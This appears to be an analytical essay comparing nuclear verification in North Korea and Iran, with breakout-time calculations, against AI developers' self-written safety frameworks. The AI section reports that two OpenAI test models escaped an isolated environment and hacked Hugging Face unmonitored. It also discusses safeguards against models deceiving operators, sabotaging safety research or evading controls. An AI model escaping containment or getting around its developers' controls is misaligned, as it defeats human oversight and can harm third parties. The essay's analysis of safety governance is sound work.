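A state can also make a bomb from uranium by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges until it contains enough of the isotope uranium-235. This requires neither a reactor nor a reprocessing plant, so cameras at Yongbyon would record nothing unusual.

The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment, but it committed North Korea to "consistently take steps" to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea, in which both promised not to possess enrichment or reprocessing facilities. North Korea could therefore fully comply with the freeze at the declared site while breaking another part of the same agreement elsewhere. The agreement itself was not entirely consistent with the 1992 promise, since it left a reprocessing plant standing for years.

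On 3–5 October 2002 James Kelly, a senior American diplomat, confronted North Korean officials in Pyongyang with intelligence about centrifuge purchases. Kelly later told PBS that in the first two meetings his counterpart angrily called the charge a fabrication. The last meeting was with Kang Sok Ju, the first vice foreign minister, who had signed the Agreed Framework. According to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Discloses Secret Nuclear Arms Program*, American officials said Kang told them, "We have a nuclear weapons program and more." On 16 October Boucher announced in *North Korean Nuclear Program* (2002) that North Korea had acknowledged enriching uranium for weapons.

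North Korea gave its version nine days later, in a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Nuclear Crisis*. The country complained that Kelly had produced no evidence, and said it had told him that it was "entitled to possess" nuclear weapons and anything more powerful. Its ambassador to the UN then declined to answer questions about an enrichment programme, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Permanent Mission of Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002). The difference between saying that a country has weapons and saying that it is entitled to them is slight in Korean. ISIS's *Sorting out conflicting reports of North Korean intentions* recounts that when a radio broadcast in November seemed to announce that the country had nuclear weapons, the BBC suggested that listeners had misheard a single syllable.

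Kang may have meant to confess, to threaten or to demand more for a new deal. The purchases are better evidence of a programme than anybody's account of his words, but they reveal little about its size. Kelly called the programme "several years old", while other officials told Congress it was in its "early stages". In an estimate posted by FAS, the CIA judged that the centrifuge effort had begun about two years earlier and that a plant under construction could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by mid-decade. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Beyond the Agreed Framework* cites reports that officials expected enough for up to six weapons a year, starting between 2004 and 2006.

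The United States and North Korea each accused the other of breaking the agreement first. The United States, Japan and South Korea said enrichment violated the Framework, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA safeguards agreement and the declaration with South Korea. North Korea replied that the United States had kept none of its promises. The consortium had only just poured the first reactor's foundations and did not expect to finish it before 2008. The United States had kept economic sanctions in place. It had also promised formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons, but a leaked policy review named North Korea as a possible nuclear target.

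Much of this complaint was fair. North Korea had threatened to reopen its frozen plants over American delays as early as May 1998 (Diamond, 1998, *N. Korea Warns On Nuclear Freeze Halts DOE Cleanup at Yongbyon*). But if the CIA's dating is right, the centrifuge effort began before George W. Bush took office, so his administration's threats cannot explain why North Korea started it.

### Three weeks in December

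On 14 November the consortium decided to stop oil shipments from December. On 12 December North Korea wrote to the IAEA that it was lifting the freeze, and asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head, asked the same day for talks between technical experts. On 14 December North Korea replied that the freeze was a matter between itself and the United States, and invited the inspectors to collect their equipment.

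According to the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), inspectors reported on 21 December that North Korean staff had cut most of the seals at the reactor and disabled surveillance there. The agency sent a list of the equipment that had to stay in place. The next day the staff cut every seal and disabled every camera at the pond that held the 8,000 rods. They cut seals at the fuel plant on 23 December and had done the same at the reprocessing plant by the end of 24 December.

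North Korea ordered the inspectors out on 27 December. ElBaradei protested that they were still needed, and on the 28th officials told the inspectors that "there would be no response". The last two were due to leave on New Year's Eve. They had watched North Korean staff cover the cameras and turn them to the wall. Inspectors took the cut seals and the tapes home.

On 6 January 2003, the IAEA's board demanded that North Korea cooperate. North Korea then announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, effective 11 January, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea apparently counted the days of notice it had already served in 1993.

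Detection was almost immediate, and other governments had months before North Korea could separate plutonium from the rods. The board referred the matter to the Security Council on 12 February, and on 9 April the Council expressed its "concern". That month a North Korean official told Kelly that his country had "almost finished" reprocessing the rods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *First U.S., N. Korea Talks End in Confusion*. He may have been exaggerating, but the claim fits Albright's estimate of the plant's speed. The Council did not impose sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea reported a nuclear test.

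Iklé asked what a country can do after it detects a violation. In this case the United States had few good options, partly because it had already used its easiest penalty. It had helped to stop the oil shipments in response to the enrichment programme, so there was no oil left to withhold when North Korea cut the seals. Withholding the new reactors would have had little immediate effect because they were years from completion, and using force risked the war that both sides had avoided in 1994.

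### Did the freeze fail?

Critics can point to what North Korea had when the freeze ended. American intelligence credited it with one or two weapons made from pre-1992 plutonium, which the freeze did not cover. It had also started work on uranium enrichment, and it regained all the sealed fuel. The Washington Post's *U.S. to raise estimate of suspected weapons* reported in April 2004 that American officials were preparing to raise their estimate from "possibly two" weapons to at least eight. The 8,000 rods could account for five or six of those.

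Defenders compare this with what North Korea could have made without a freeze. Albright calculated a reactor's yearly output of plutonium, in kilograms, as

P × C × 365 × 0.0009,

where P is its thermal power in megawatts and C is the fraction of full output it achieves over the year. With P at 25 and C at 60 per cent, the small reactor would have made about 5 kilograms a year, or 40 over the eight years. At the 5 kilograms per weapon that Albright used, that is eight weapons. The CIA's figure of 6 kilograms a year gives slightly more.

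Larger and much more speculative claims rest on the two unfinished reactors, which the CIA thought could together produce about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year. In 1994, Albright projected that the one nearer completion would start in 1997. On that schedule, it would have added 200 kilograms by the end of 2002, enough for 40 weapons. The larger reactor, at Taechon, was still under construction in 2007, more than four years after the freeze ended. Eight idle years may have ruined it, or North Korea might never have managed to finish it even without the freeze.

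Even by the cautious estimate, the freeze held back more plutonium than North Korea recovered when the freeze ended. It succeeded in limiting production at Yongbyon but failed to keep North Korea from getting nuclear weapons. Its most serious weakness was probably that it left the rods in the country until the new reactors were well advanced. If the rods had gone abroad in the 1990s, North Korea could still have cut the seals in 2002, but its small reactor would have needed four or five years to replace the plutonium in them. North Korea might not have signed on those terms, because the rods were also its best protection against the United States failing to deliver.

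## Iran's nuclear limits and the loss of monitoring

North Korea agreed in 1994 to shut down its plutonium plants, whereas Iran agreed in 2015 only to scale back its uranium enrichment. Iran said it needed its thousands of centrifuges to make reactor fuel, but the same machines can make bomb material.

Iran concluded the agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union, and they lifted sanctions in return. In the text, reproduced in The Iran Primer's *The Final Deal* (2015), Iran promises that it will "under no circumstances" ever seek nuclear weapons. Iran would still have the plants and staff to break that promise, so the negotiators also limited how quickly it could do so. They wanted Iran to need about a year to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, a period known as the breakout time. Before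 the agreement, the US government had estimated it at two to three months.

### How the limits bought a year

Under the nuclear annex, which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) reproduces as *Annex I*, Iran could enrich uranium with at most 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, for ten years. For 15 years it was not allowed to enrich above 3.67 per cent uranium-235 (weapons use about 90 per cent) or hold more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium gas. The advocacy group NIAC put total installed centrifuges at 6,104, a cut of two-thirds. The other 1,044 were at Fordow, an underground plant where Iran was not allowed to enrich uranium.

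Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). Suppose a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and T kilograms of waste, with uranium-235 shares x_F, x_P and x_T. The work is

SWU = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)).

The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a bomb. About 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent contains that much. Producing it from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units (SWU), and an IR-1 centrifuge provides roughly 0.9 SWU a year. Before the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran had about 10,000 centrifuges running and several tonnes of low-enriched uranium.

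| Enriched uranium available | Centrifuges | Work left (SWU) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several tonnes at 3.67% | 10,000 | 1,460 | 2 months |
| Several tonnes at 3.67% | 5,060 | 1,460 | 4 months |
| 300 kg of gas at 3.67% | 5,060 | 4,420 | 12 months |
| 300 kg of gas at 20% | 5,060 | 290 | 3 weeks |

Halving the number of centrifuges doubles the breakout time. The stockpile limit then triples it, because 300 kilograms of gas contains only about a quarter of the enriched uranium Iran would need for a bomb, and Iran would have to make the rest from natural uranium. The enrichment level mattered too. Most of the enrichment work goes into reaching the first few per cent, so the same weight of gas at 20 per cent would cut the breakout time to about three weeks, as the last row shows.

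The calculation leaves out the time needed to rearrange the machines and assumes that Iran would not add any. Iran could have added some, because it did not have to destroy its spare centrifuges. It stored them under IAEA monitoring in a hall at Natanz, its main enrichment site. Reinstalling them would have shortened the breakout time, but inspectors would have seen Iran removing them from storage.

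A year is a sensible target under the timing condition for deterrence. If inspectors noticed a breach within a week or two, governments would still have most of the year to confirm it and respond. But the target covered only the time needed to produce the material for a bomb, at plants that inspectors knew about. It was also temporary, because the centrifuge limit was due to end in January 2026. After that, the breakout time could have fallen even if everybody had kept the agreement.

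### Following the uranium and the machines

Iran allowed instruments at its enrichment plants that continuously measured the enrichment level. Each device works out the amount of uranium-235 in a pipe from its gamma rays, and the total amount of uranium from the gas's pressure and temperature. The ratio of the two is the enrichment level, so inspectors do not have to wait for a laboratory to analyse a sample. Electronic seals sent their status to inspectors on the site, and inspectors could visit Natanz every day.

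The agreement also dealt with the completeness problem by extending monitoring to the supplies that a secret plant would need. It allowed the IAEA to check for 25 years that all of Iran's uranium ore concentrate, the powder milled from mined ore, went to a declared conversion plant. For 20 years, the IAEA could also count and number every rotor tube and bellows, the main moving parts of a centrifuge, and watch the machines that made them. A secret enrichment plant would therefore have needed its own supply of uranium and centrifuges as well as a hidden building. Iran could still have used parts made before the count or imported some, but that would have been much harder than supplying a hidden plant from its declared factories. IAEA (2025) estimated the cost of this monitoring, together with the wider access under Iran's additional protocol, at €10.4 million a year.

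If inspectors suspected an undeclared site, they first had to explain why and ask Iran to clarify. If its answer did not satisfy them, they could request access, and the two sides then had 14 days to agree on a solution. If they could not agree, a commission of the eight parties had seven days to advise on what Iran should do, and Iran had three more days to do it. The commission's advice needed only five votes, so the United States, the three European governments and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

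Critics objected that 24 days gave Iran time to clean up a site before inspectors arrived. This objection was weak for work with uranium, because traces are hard to remove. In 2020 Iran refused inspectors access to two suspected sites for months, until an agreement in August (described by Crisis Group). The inspectors' samples still contained uranium particles. The objection was stronger for work without nuclear material, such as computer modelling of an explosion. The nuclear deal banned such work, but a few people could do it in an ordinary office and easily remove the computer within 24 days.

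### Keeping the limits after hiding the past

The limits took effect in January 2016. By then, the IAEA had certified that Iran had got rid of 98 per cent of its enriched uranium and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (Iran Deal) Implementation and Provisions* (2016).

In its later reports the agency found Iran within the limits on centrifuges, enrichment and uranium stocks. Twice in 2016 Iran held slightly more than 130 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors use, but the annex gave 130 tonnes only as an estimate of Iran's needs. The United States withdrew in May 2018 and brought back its sanctions, but the agency still found Iran within the uranium limits for another year.

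The main objection to relying on these findings was that Iran had lied before. The IAEA concluded in December 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb until the end of 2003, and some further activities until 2009. Iran denied it. The 2015 agreement required Iran only to "complete all activities" in a plan for answering the agency's questions, so Iran could formally comply without telling the truth. Israeli agents took an Iranian archive on the weapons work from Tehran, and Israel made part of it public in April 2018. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taleghan 2*, the archive revealed much about two former weapons sites, and Iran has never answered the IAEA's questions about them.

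Supporters replied that the limits did not depend on trust, as President Barack Obama had said on the day of the agreement. A plant with 5,060 centrifuges can enrich uranium only so fast, whether or not its owner is honest, and inspectors could count the machines.

This reply is good for the declared plants but weaker for hidden ones, because inspectors need to know what a country did in the past to judge what equipment and material it may still have. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, say that from 2015 to 2018 the agency stopped investigating Iran's covert work, and that it opened a major new investigation in 2019. Past weapons work could also shorten the time needed to turn bomb material into a finished bomb, which the one-year target did not include. Still, a government that distrusts Iran has more reason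 to want Iran's centrifuges counted, and leaving the agreement did not make up for Iran's silence about the past.

### Breaking the limits in public

In May 2019 Iran announced that it would give up its commitments in stages unless the other parties made up for the American sanctions. It argued that the agreement allowed this once the United States had stopped complying. In July it exceeded the stockpile limit and then the enrichment limit. It then dropped the restrictions on centrifuge research, resumed enrichment at Fordow and, in January 2020, rejected any limit on the number of centrifuges.

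Iran announced each step in advance, and inspectors confirmed it. Crisis Group reports that in September 2020 the IAEA could still verify that Iran had not diverted any of its declared nuclear material. Detection worked almost perfectly but could not deter Iran, because Iran wanted the other parties to see each breach. The threat of sanctions was also much weaker because the United States had already imposed them while Iran was complying.

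Iran began to restrict the monitoring in 2021. After the killing of a leading nuclear scientist in November 2020, which Iran blamed on Israel, its parliament passed a law ordering more enrichment and an end to the extra inspections unless sanctions were lifted. Iran began enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021, stopped applying the additional protocol in February, and began enriching to 60 per cent in April. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors have had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make, assemble and test centrifuges.

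At first the cameras kept recording, but Iran withheld the recordings and promised to hand them over only if sanctions were lifted. In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticised its lack of cooperation, Iran removed 27 cameras and the continuous enrichment monitors at Natanz. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and measure the uranium. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress in February 2023 that Iran's breakout time was down to about 12 days. Iran's potential output was still rising in November 2024, according to *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2024).

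### Why inspectors cannot fill a gap later

Continuity of knowledge is the unbroken record that lets inspectors rule out unseen changes. It starts with a verified count, after which inspectors use seals, cameras and visits to account for everything that enters or leaves. If the record breaks, they can count again, but the new count does not show what left in the meantime.

In a hypothetical example, inspectors count 1,000 rotor tubes and then lose access for three years to a workshop that can make 100 a month. When they return, Iran shows them 3,000 tubes and says it made 2,000 while they were away. The inspectors can confirm that the 3,000 exist, but the workshop could have made 3,600 in that time, so as many as 1,600 more could be somewhere else. Even perfect monitoring from then on would leave those possible 1,600 tubes unaccounted for.

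Production records, purchases of raw material and interviews with staff could narrow the range. But most of this evidence would come from Iran, which might have made up the records to fit its declaration of 3,000 tubes. If Iran handed over the old recordings, they would help with the period before June 2022, though inspectors would have to establish that nobody had altered them. There are no later recordings from the missing cameras.

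Inspectors can miss visits to stored uranium without losing track of it, provided the seals are still intact. If a seal is broken or a container is missing, they can measure the uranium they find, but they may not be able to tell whether the rest is buried, destroyed or in another tunnel.

### The strikes and the missing inventory

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations over undeclared nuclear material and activities. This finding was separate from the 2015 limits. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

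Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, described the strikes as a major blow to both Iran's nuclear programme and the verification regime. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) cites an estimate that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges. The IAEA also lost track of the uranium it had been checking almost daily until then.

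In September 2025 Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on bringing inspectors back. It did not last, because Britain, France and Germany were already restoring the UN sanctions that the 2015 agreement had lifted. Under the "snapback" procedure, sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them off, so Russia and China could not veto their return. The three governments wanted Iran to talk directly to the United States, cooperate fully with inspectors and account for its uranium, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.

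The sanctions took effect late that month. Iran let inspectors into some undamaged sites but not the bombed ones, and on 20 November it told Grossi that the Cairo agreement was over. The snapback procedure worked as its designers intended, since nobody could block the return of sanctions. But it did not restore the inspectors' full access, and the Europeans had now used their strongest penalty.

American and Israeli forces attacked again on 28 February 2026. On 17 June, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum. Under a final deal, Iran's enriched uranium could be diluted inside the country under IAEA supervision, and a week later Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But President Donald Trump declared the memorandum finished on 8 July. In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to three,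 with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto new measures, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

By November inspectors had regular access only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which they visited in June, September and October. In the agency's report of 13 November, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian, Grossi says that Iran refused every other inspection he requested in the reporting period. He could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, but this does not mean he found that Iran had diverted any.

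Iran says it cannot allow normal inspections while the United States threatens to bomb the sites again. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). The United States has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran warned that the reward could turn inspectors into spies, and Grossi promised to protect confidential information, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

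Coe and Vaynman describe the same fear in Iraq, and Iran has more reason for it than most governments because it was bombed the day after an IAEA resolution. That timing does not show that inspectors helped choose targets. Secrecy would also help Iran if it were moving its uranium, and outsiders cannot tell which motive matters more.

The agency's last full estimate is that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, almost 50 times the 2015 limit. Of this, 440.9 kilograms was enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In March 2026 Grossi said that about 200 kilograms of it was in tunnels at Isfahan when inspectors last checked and was probably still there, according to Asia Today's *IAEA, 이스파한에 고농축 우라늄 있을 것*. Satellite images had shown no sign that anyone had removed it, but they had shown regular traffic at the tunnel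 entrance. Such images cannot show the enrichment level of a vehicle's cargo, and in February the agency asked Iran to let inspectors check.

Another image, from 9 June 2025, shows a lorry carrying 18 blue containers into an Isfahan tunnel. In an interview carried by the Greek news site Enikos, Grossi said his inspectors could not confirm that the uranium and the agency's seals were still in place, and called his account a best estimate. Any uranium that is not at Isfahan may be under rubble at the other bombed plants or somewhere else.

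The strikes may have lengthened Iran's breakout time, but nobody outside the country can now calculate it. By the same calculation as before, turning about 43 kilograms of the 60 per cent material into enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb would take about 85 SWU, less than 2 per cent of the work needed from natural uranium. About 1,100 of the old IR-1 centrifuges could do it in a month, and newer types would need far fewer machines. The IAEA does not know how many centrifuges Iran has left, or whether a new underground plant at Isfahan contains any. Grossi said the plant could be "simply an empty hall", according to Dawn's *IAEA does not know status of new Iranian enrichment facility in Isfahan*. His inspectors were due to see it in June 2025 but cancelled the visit when the bombing began.

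## AI developers' safety frameworks that the developer can rewrite

An AI developer writes its own limits, publishes them in a frontier safety framework, and can replace that framework a month later. Iran, by contrast, exceeded its nuclear limits but could not rewrite them, because seven other parties had agreed to the same text.

The frameworks grew out of promises to governments. In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House that they would test new models before release, partly with outside experts. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group promised to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Twelve companies then published frameworks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). On 29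 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord, which the Associated Press reported covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. All these promises are voluntary, and the Seoul promise let each company choose its own thresholds.

### From a test score to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of AI capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

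Suppose OpenAI has a new model that is good at hacking. Before release, staff run automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. They test a version that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could do with it. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, which can ask for deeper tests.

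The model counts as High in cybersecurity if the panel finds that it can, for example, automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. The framework then requires safeguards against theft of the model and misuse by customers. For large-scale use inside the company, it also requires safeguards against misalignment, where the model itself acts against its operators' intentions. A second report describes the safeguards, and the panel judges whether they are sufficient.

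The panel can only make recommendations. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone they designate, makes all final decisions, including whether to release. Leadership also appoints the panel's members for a year at a time and can decide without the panel, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and the board can reverse them, but nobody outside the company can do so. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so unless the board intervenes, the person who decides whether a model meets the rules can also change them.

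### Room for judgement

Much depends on whether a model has crossed a threshold, which OpenAI decides by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including test scores. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that it looked "awfully like" OpenAI had a model that met the Critical criteria. OpenAI later designated a different model, Astra, as Critical.

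Nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A company can therefore fail to apply its own safeguards because it misjudges its model, even if it doesn't intend to evade them.

The framework requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI also judges what is sufficient. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" on the level of assurance.

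The framework's strictest rule requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model, but only until OpenAI itself has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced "preliminary evidence" that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI had paused about two weeks of one kind of training and put its largest planned run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* and described the safeguards it required at that level. It launched the model the same month.

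A company that finishes its safeguards before it makes the designation never has to halt under this rule. That may be good, because it gives the company a reason to build safeguards early. But outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI made the designation once it had the evidence about Astra or waited until the safeguards were ready.

OpenAI had also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. It was rewriting the framework in August, and on 28 September, four weeks after the designation, it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. This was not a breach, because OpenAI had only said that it expected to make the update, but it meant that some of the rules for its most dangerous model were in blog posts.

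Even finding the right document can take some work. Since May 2026, OpenAI has had a second safety framework for its legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires of itself if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

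OpenAI argues that its own safeguards can prevent less of the danger because the rival has already raised it. This is reasonable, since a criminal whom OpenAI's model refuses to help will use the rival's instead. But Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when the framework came out, and Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure risk against their competitors could weaken their standards together.

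In a hypothetical example, three companies have safeguards that stop 90, 80 and 50 per cent of attempts at misuse. If the first two have a clause like OpenAI's, both could weaken their safeguards until they stop only 51 per cent. If the third then drops to 30 per cent, they could drop to 31. The clause stops a company from becoming the least careful in the industry, but it lets the least careful company set the minimum for the others. The condition about overall risk limits these reductions, but each company assesses for itself whether it meets that condition.

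The duty to confirm what a rival has done is also hard to carry out, because OpenAI knows as little about other companies' safeguards as outsiders know about OpenAI's. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has complained of having to make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Outsiders can at least check whether OpenAI has announced a change.

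Anthropic went further and removed a promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, tied stricter safeguards to higher levels of capability. It also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

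In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish roadmaps with detailed safety goals, and reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The argument for dropping the pledge is that if one careful company stops while its competitors carry on, dangerous models will still be built, but by developers with weaker safeguards.

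Critics objected that Anthropic had stated clearly in the old policy when it would pause, whatever anybody else did. If Anthropic had always meant a conditional promise, it could have written one. This objection is strong, because competition was easy to foresee in 2023 and the pledge was most valuable when a rival was close behind. Fearon's model of civil war predicts that a promise will fail at about this point, when keeping it requires a large sacrifice. The new policy also seems hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop models whose risks a company cannot control, unless a company may set its thresholds according to what its rivals do.

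In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, "even if not required" by its policy, according to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). Any company has that freedom. Outsiders could have called a failure to pause a breach of the old pledge, but Anthropic would not breach the clarification by choosing not to pause.

### What a version history can prove

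Anthropic's version history is better evidence than most companies offer. It dates every version and links to a comparison with the previous text for four of the eight versions listed by May 2026. It also shows that revisions have both weakened and strengthened the framework. In April 2026, for example, the company strengthened it by allowing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of management, to request outside review of the risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers.

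On 14 May 2025, Anthropic instead loosened its "ASL-3" security standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it had to guard against. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under pressure from a state. Anthropic called the change minor. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. The rule therefore became easier to meet just before it first applied, but the timing doesn't establish why. Anthropic may have learned that no company could meet the old requirement.

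Some breaches become public only because the company reports them. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It said the delay had produced better tests, and it extended the interval to six months. As with the company that swaps its leaked test questions, a formal breach may have served the rule's purpose.

A more serious admission was that some of the tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. Tests without these techniques can make a dangerous model look harmless. Anthropic thought the risk of greatly underestimating a model's abilities was low, but outsiders could not have learned of the omission from the policy.

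### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The accompanying safety report, *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, describes this as the first launch that OpenAI was "treating as High capability in the Cybersecurity domain". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but was "activating the associated safeguards" as a precaution.

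Within days The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that some of those safeguards were missing. According to its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the classification "should have triggered misalignment safeguards", which guard against a model that deceives its operators, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. At the launch, OpenAI announced safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to advanced capabilities and enforcement against abuse (quoted in Fortune, 2026). These measures seem aimed mainly at people who misuse the model. The Midas Project also alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53, a California law on AI safety.

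According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report, where it wrote that the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

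Both sides relied on one row of a table in the *Preparedness Framework*. One column describes two risks of a model that is High in cybersecurity. Criminals could launch many more attacks, and the model, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", might get around OpenAI's own controls. The next column lists the required safeguards, including those against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", but does not contain the word "autonomy".

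The Midas Project bases its reading on the second column, where the list of requirements contains no condition about autonomy and the other safeguards apply to every model that is High in cybersecurity. OpenAI reads each safeguard as addressing a risk described beside it, and the risk from misalignment as arising only when the model is also autonomous. A later table is no clearer, because it requires a misalignment report for a model with High capability in any category, but does so in an entry about long-range autonomy.

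The Midas Project's reading of the requirement is more natural, but OpenAI's reading better explains why the requirement exists. Neither reading is absurd. If OpenAI had released the model without any protection against misuse, anyone could have found a violation by comparing its conduct with the text. Here, whether OpenAI complied depends on what the text means, and OpenAI wrote it.

Outsiders can still ask when a company adopted its reading. OpenAI published its clarification with the release, when the stricter reading would have been most burdensome, although it had had almost ten months to correct the table. This counts against OpenAI but does not prove bad faith, because the company may not have noticed the problem until it had a model the row applied to. In Nepal, negotiation records showed that the army had asked for the exception it later claimed to have. OpenAI had no negotiating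 partner, so any evidence of what it meant in April 2025 is in its own files.

Agreeing on how to read the framework would not settle whether OpenAI broke it. Under OpenAI's reading, someone has to establish that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The framework lists that ability among its "research categories", some of which need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously. Under The Midas Project's reading, someone has to establish how OpenAI's employees used the model, because the framework's table requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. For public release, the table lists only safeguards against misuse, so the alleged breach took place mostly where outsiders could not see it. According to Fortune, OpenAI answered that the framework did not require the misalignment safeguards, which leaves open how much protection it had in practice.

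If OpenAI was right, it achieved formal compliance. Effective compliance depends on whether its models could get around its controls, which is the second risk in the table. Five months later, other OpenAI models got around its controls when they attacked Hugging Face. The attack cannot show that GPT-5.3-Codex was unsafe, but it weakens any argument that the safeguards were a formality.

### Scoring what companies publish

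In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues measured how much 12 companies promise in their frameworks, scoring each company on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they quoted the framework, explained their reasoning and suggested an improvement, so that readers could check their judgement.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve companies would have scored 54 per cent.

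| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practice among the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and other treatment of risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
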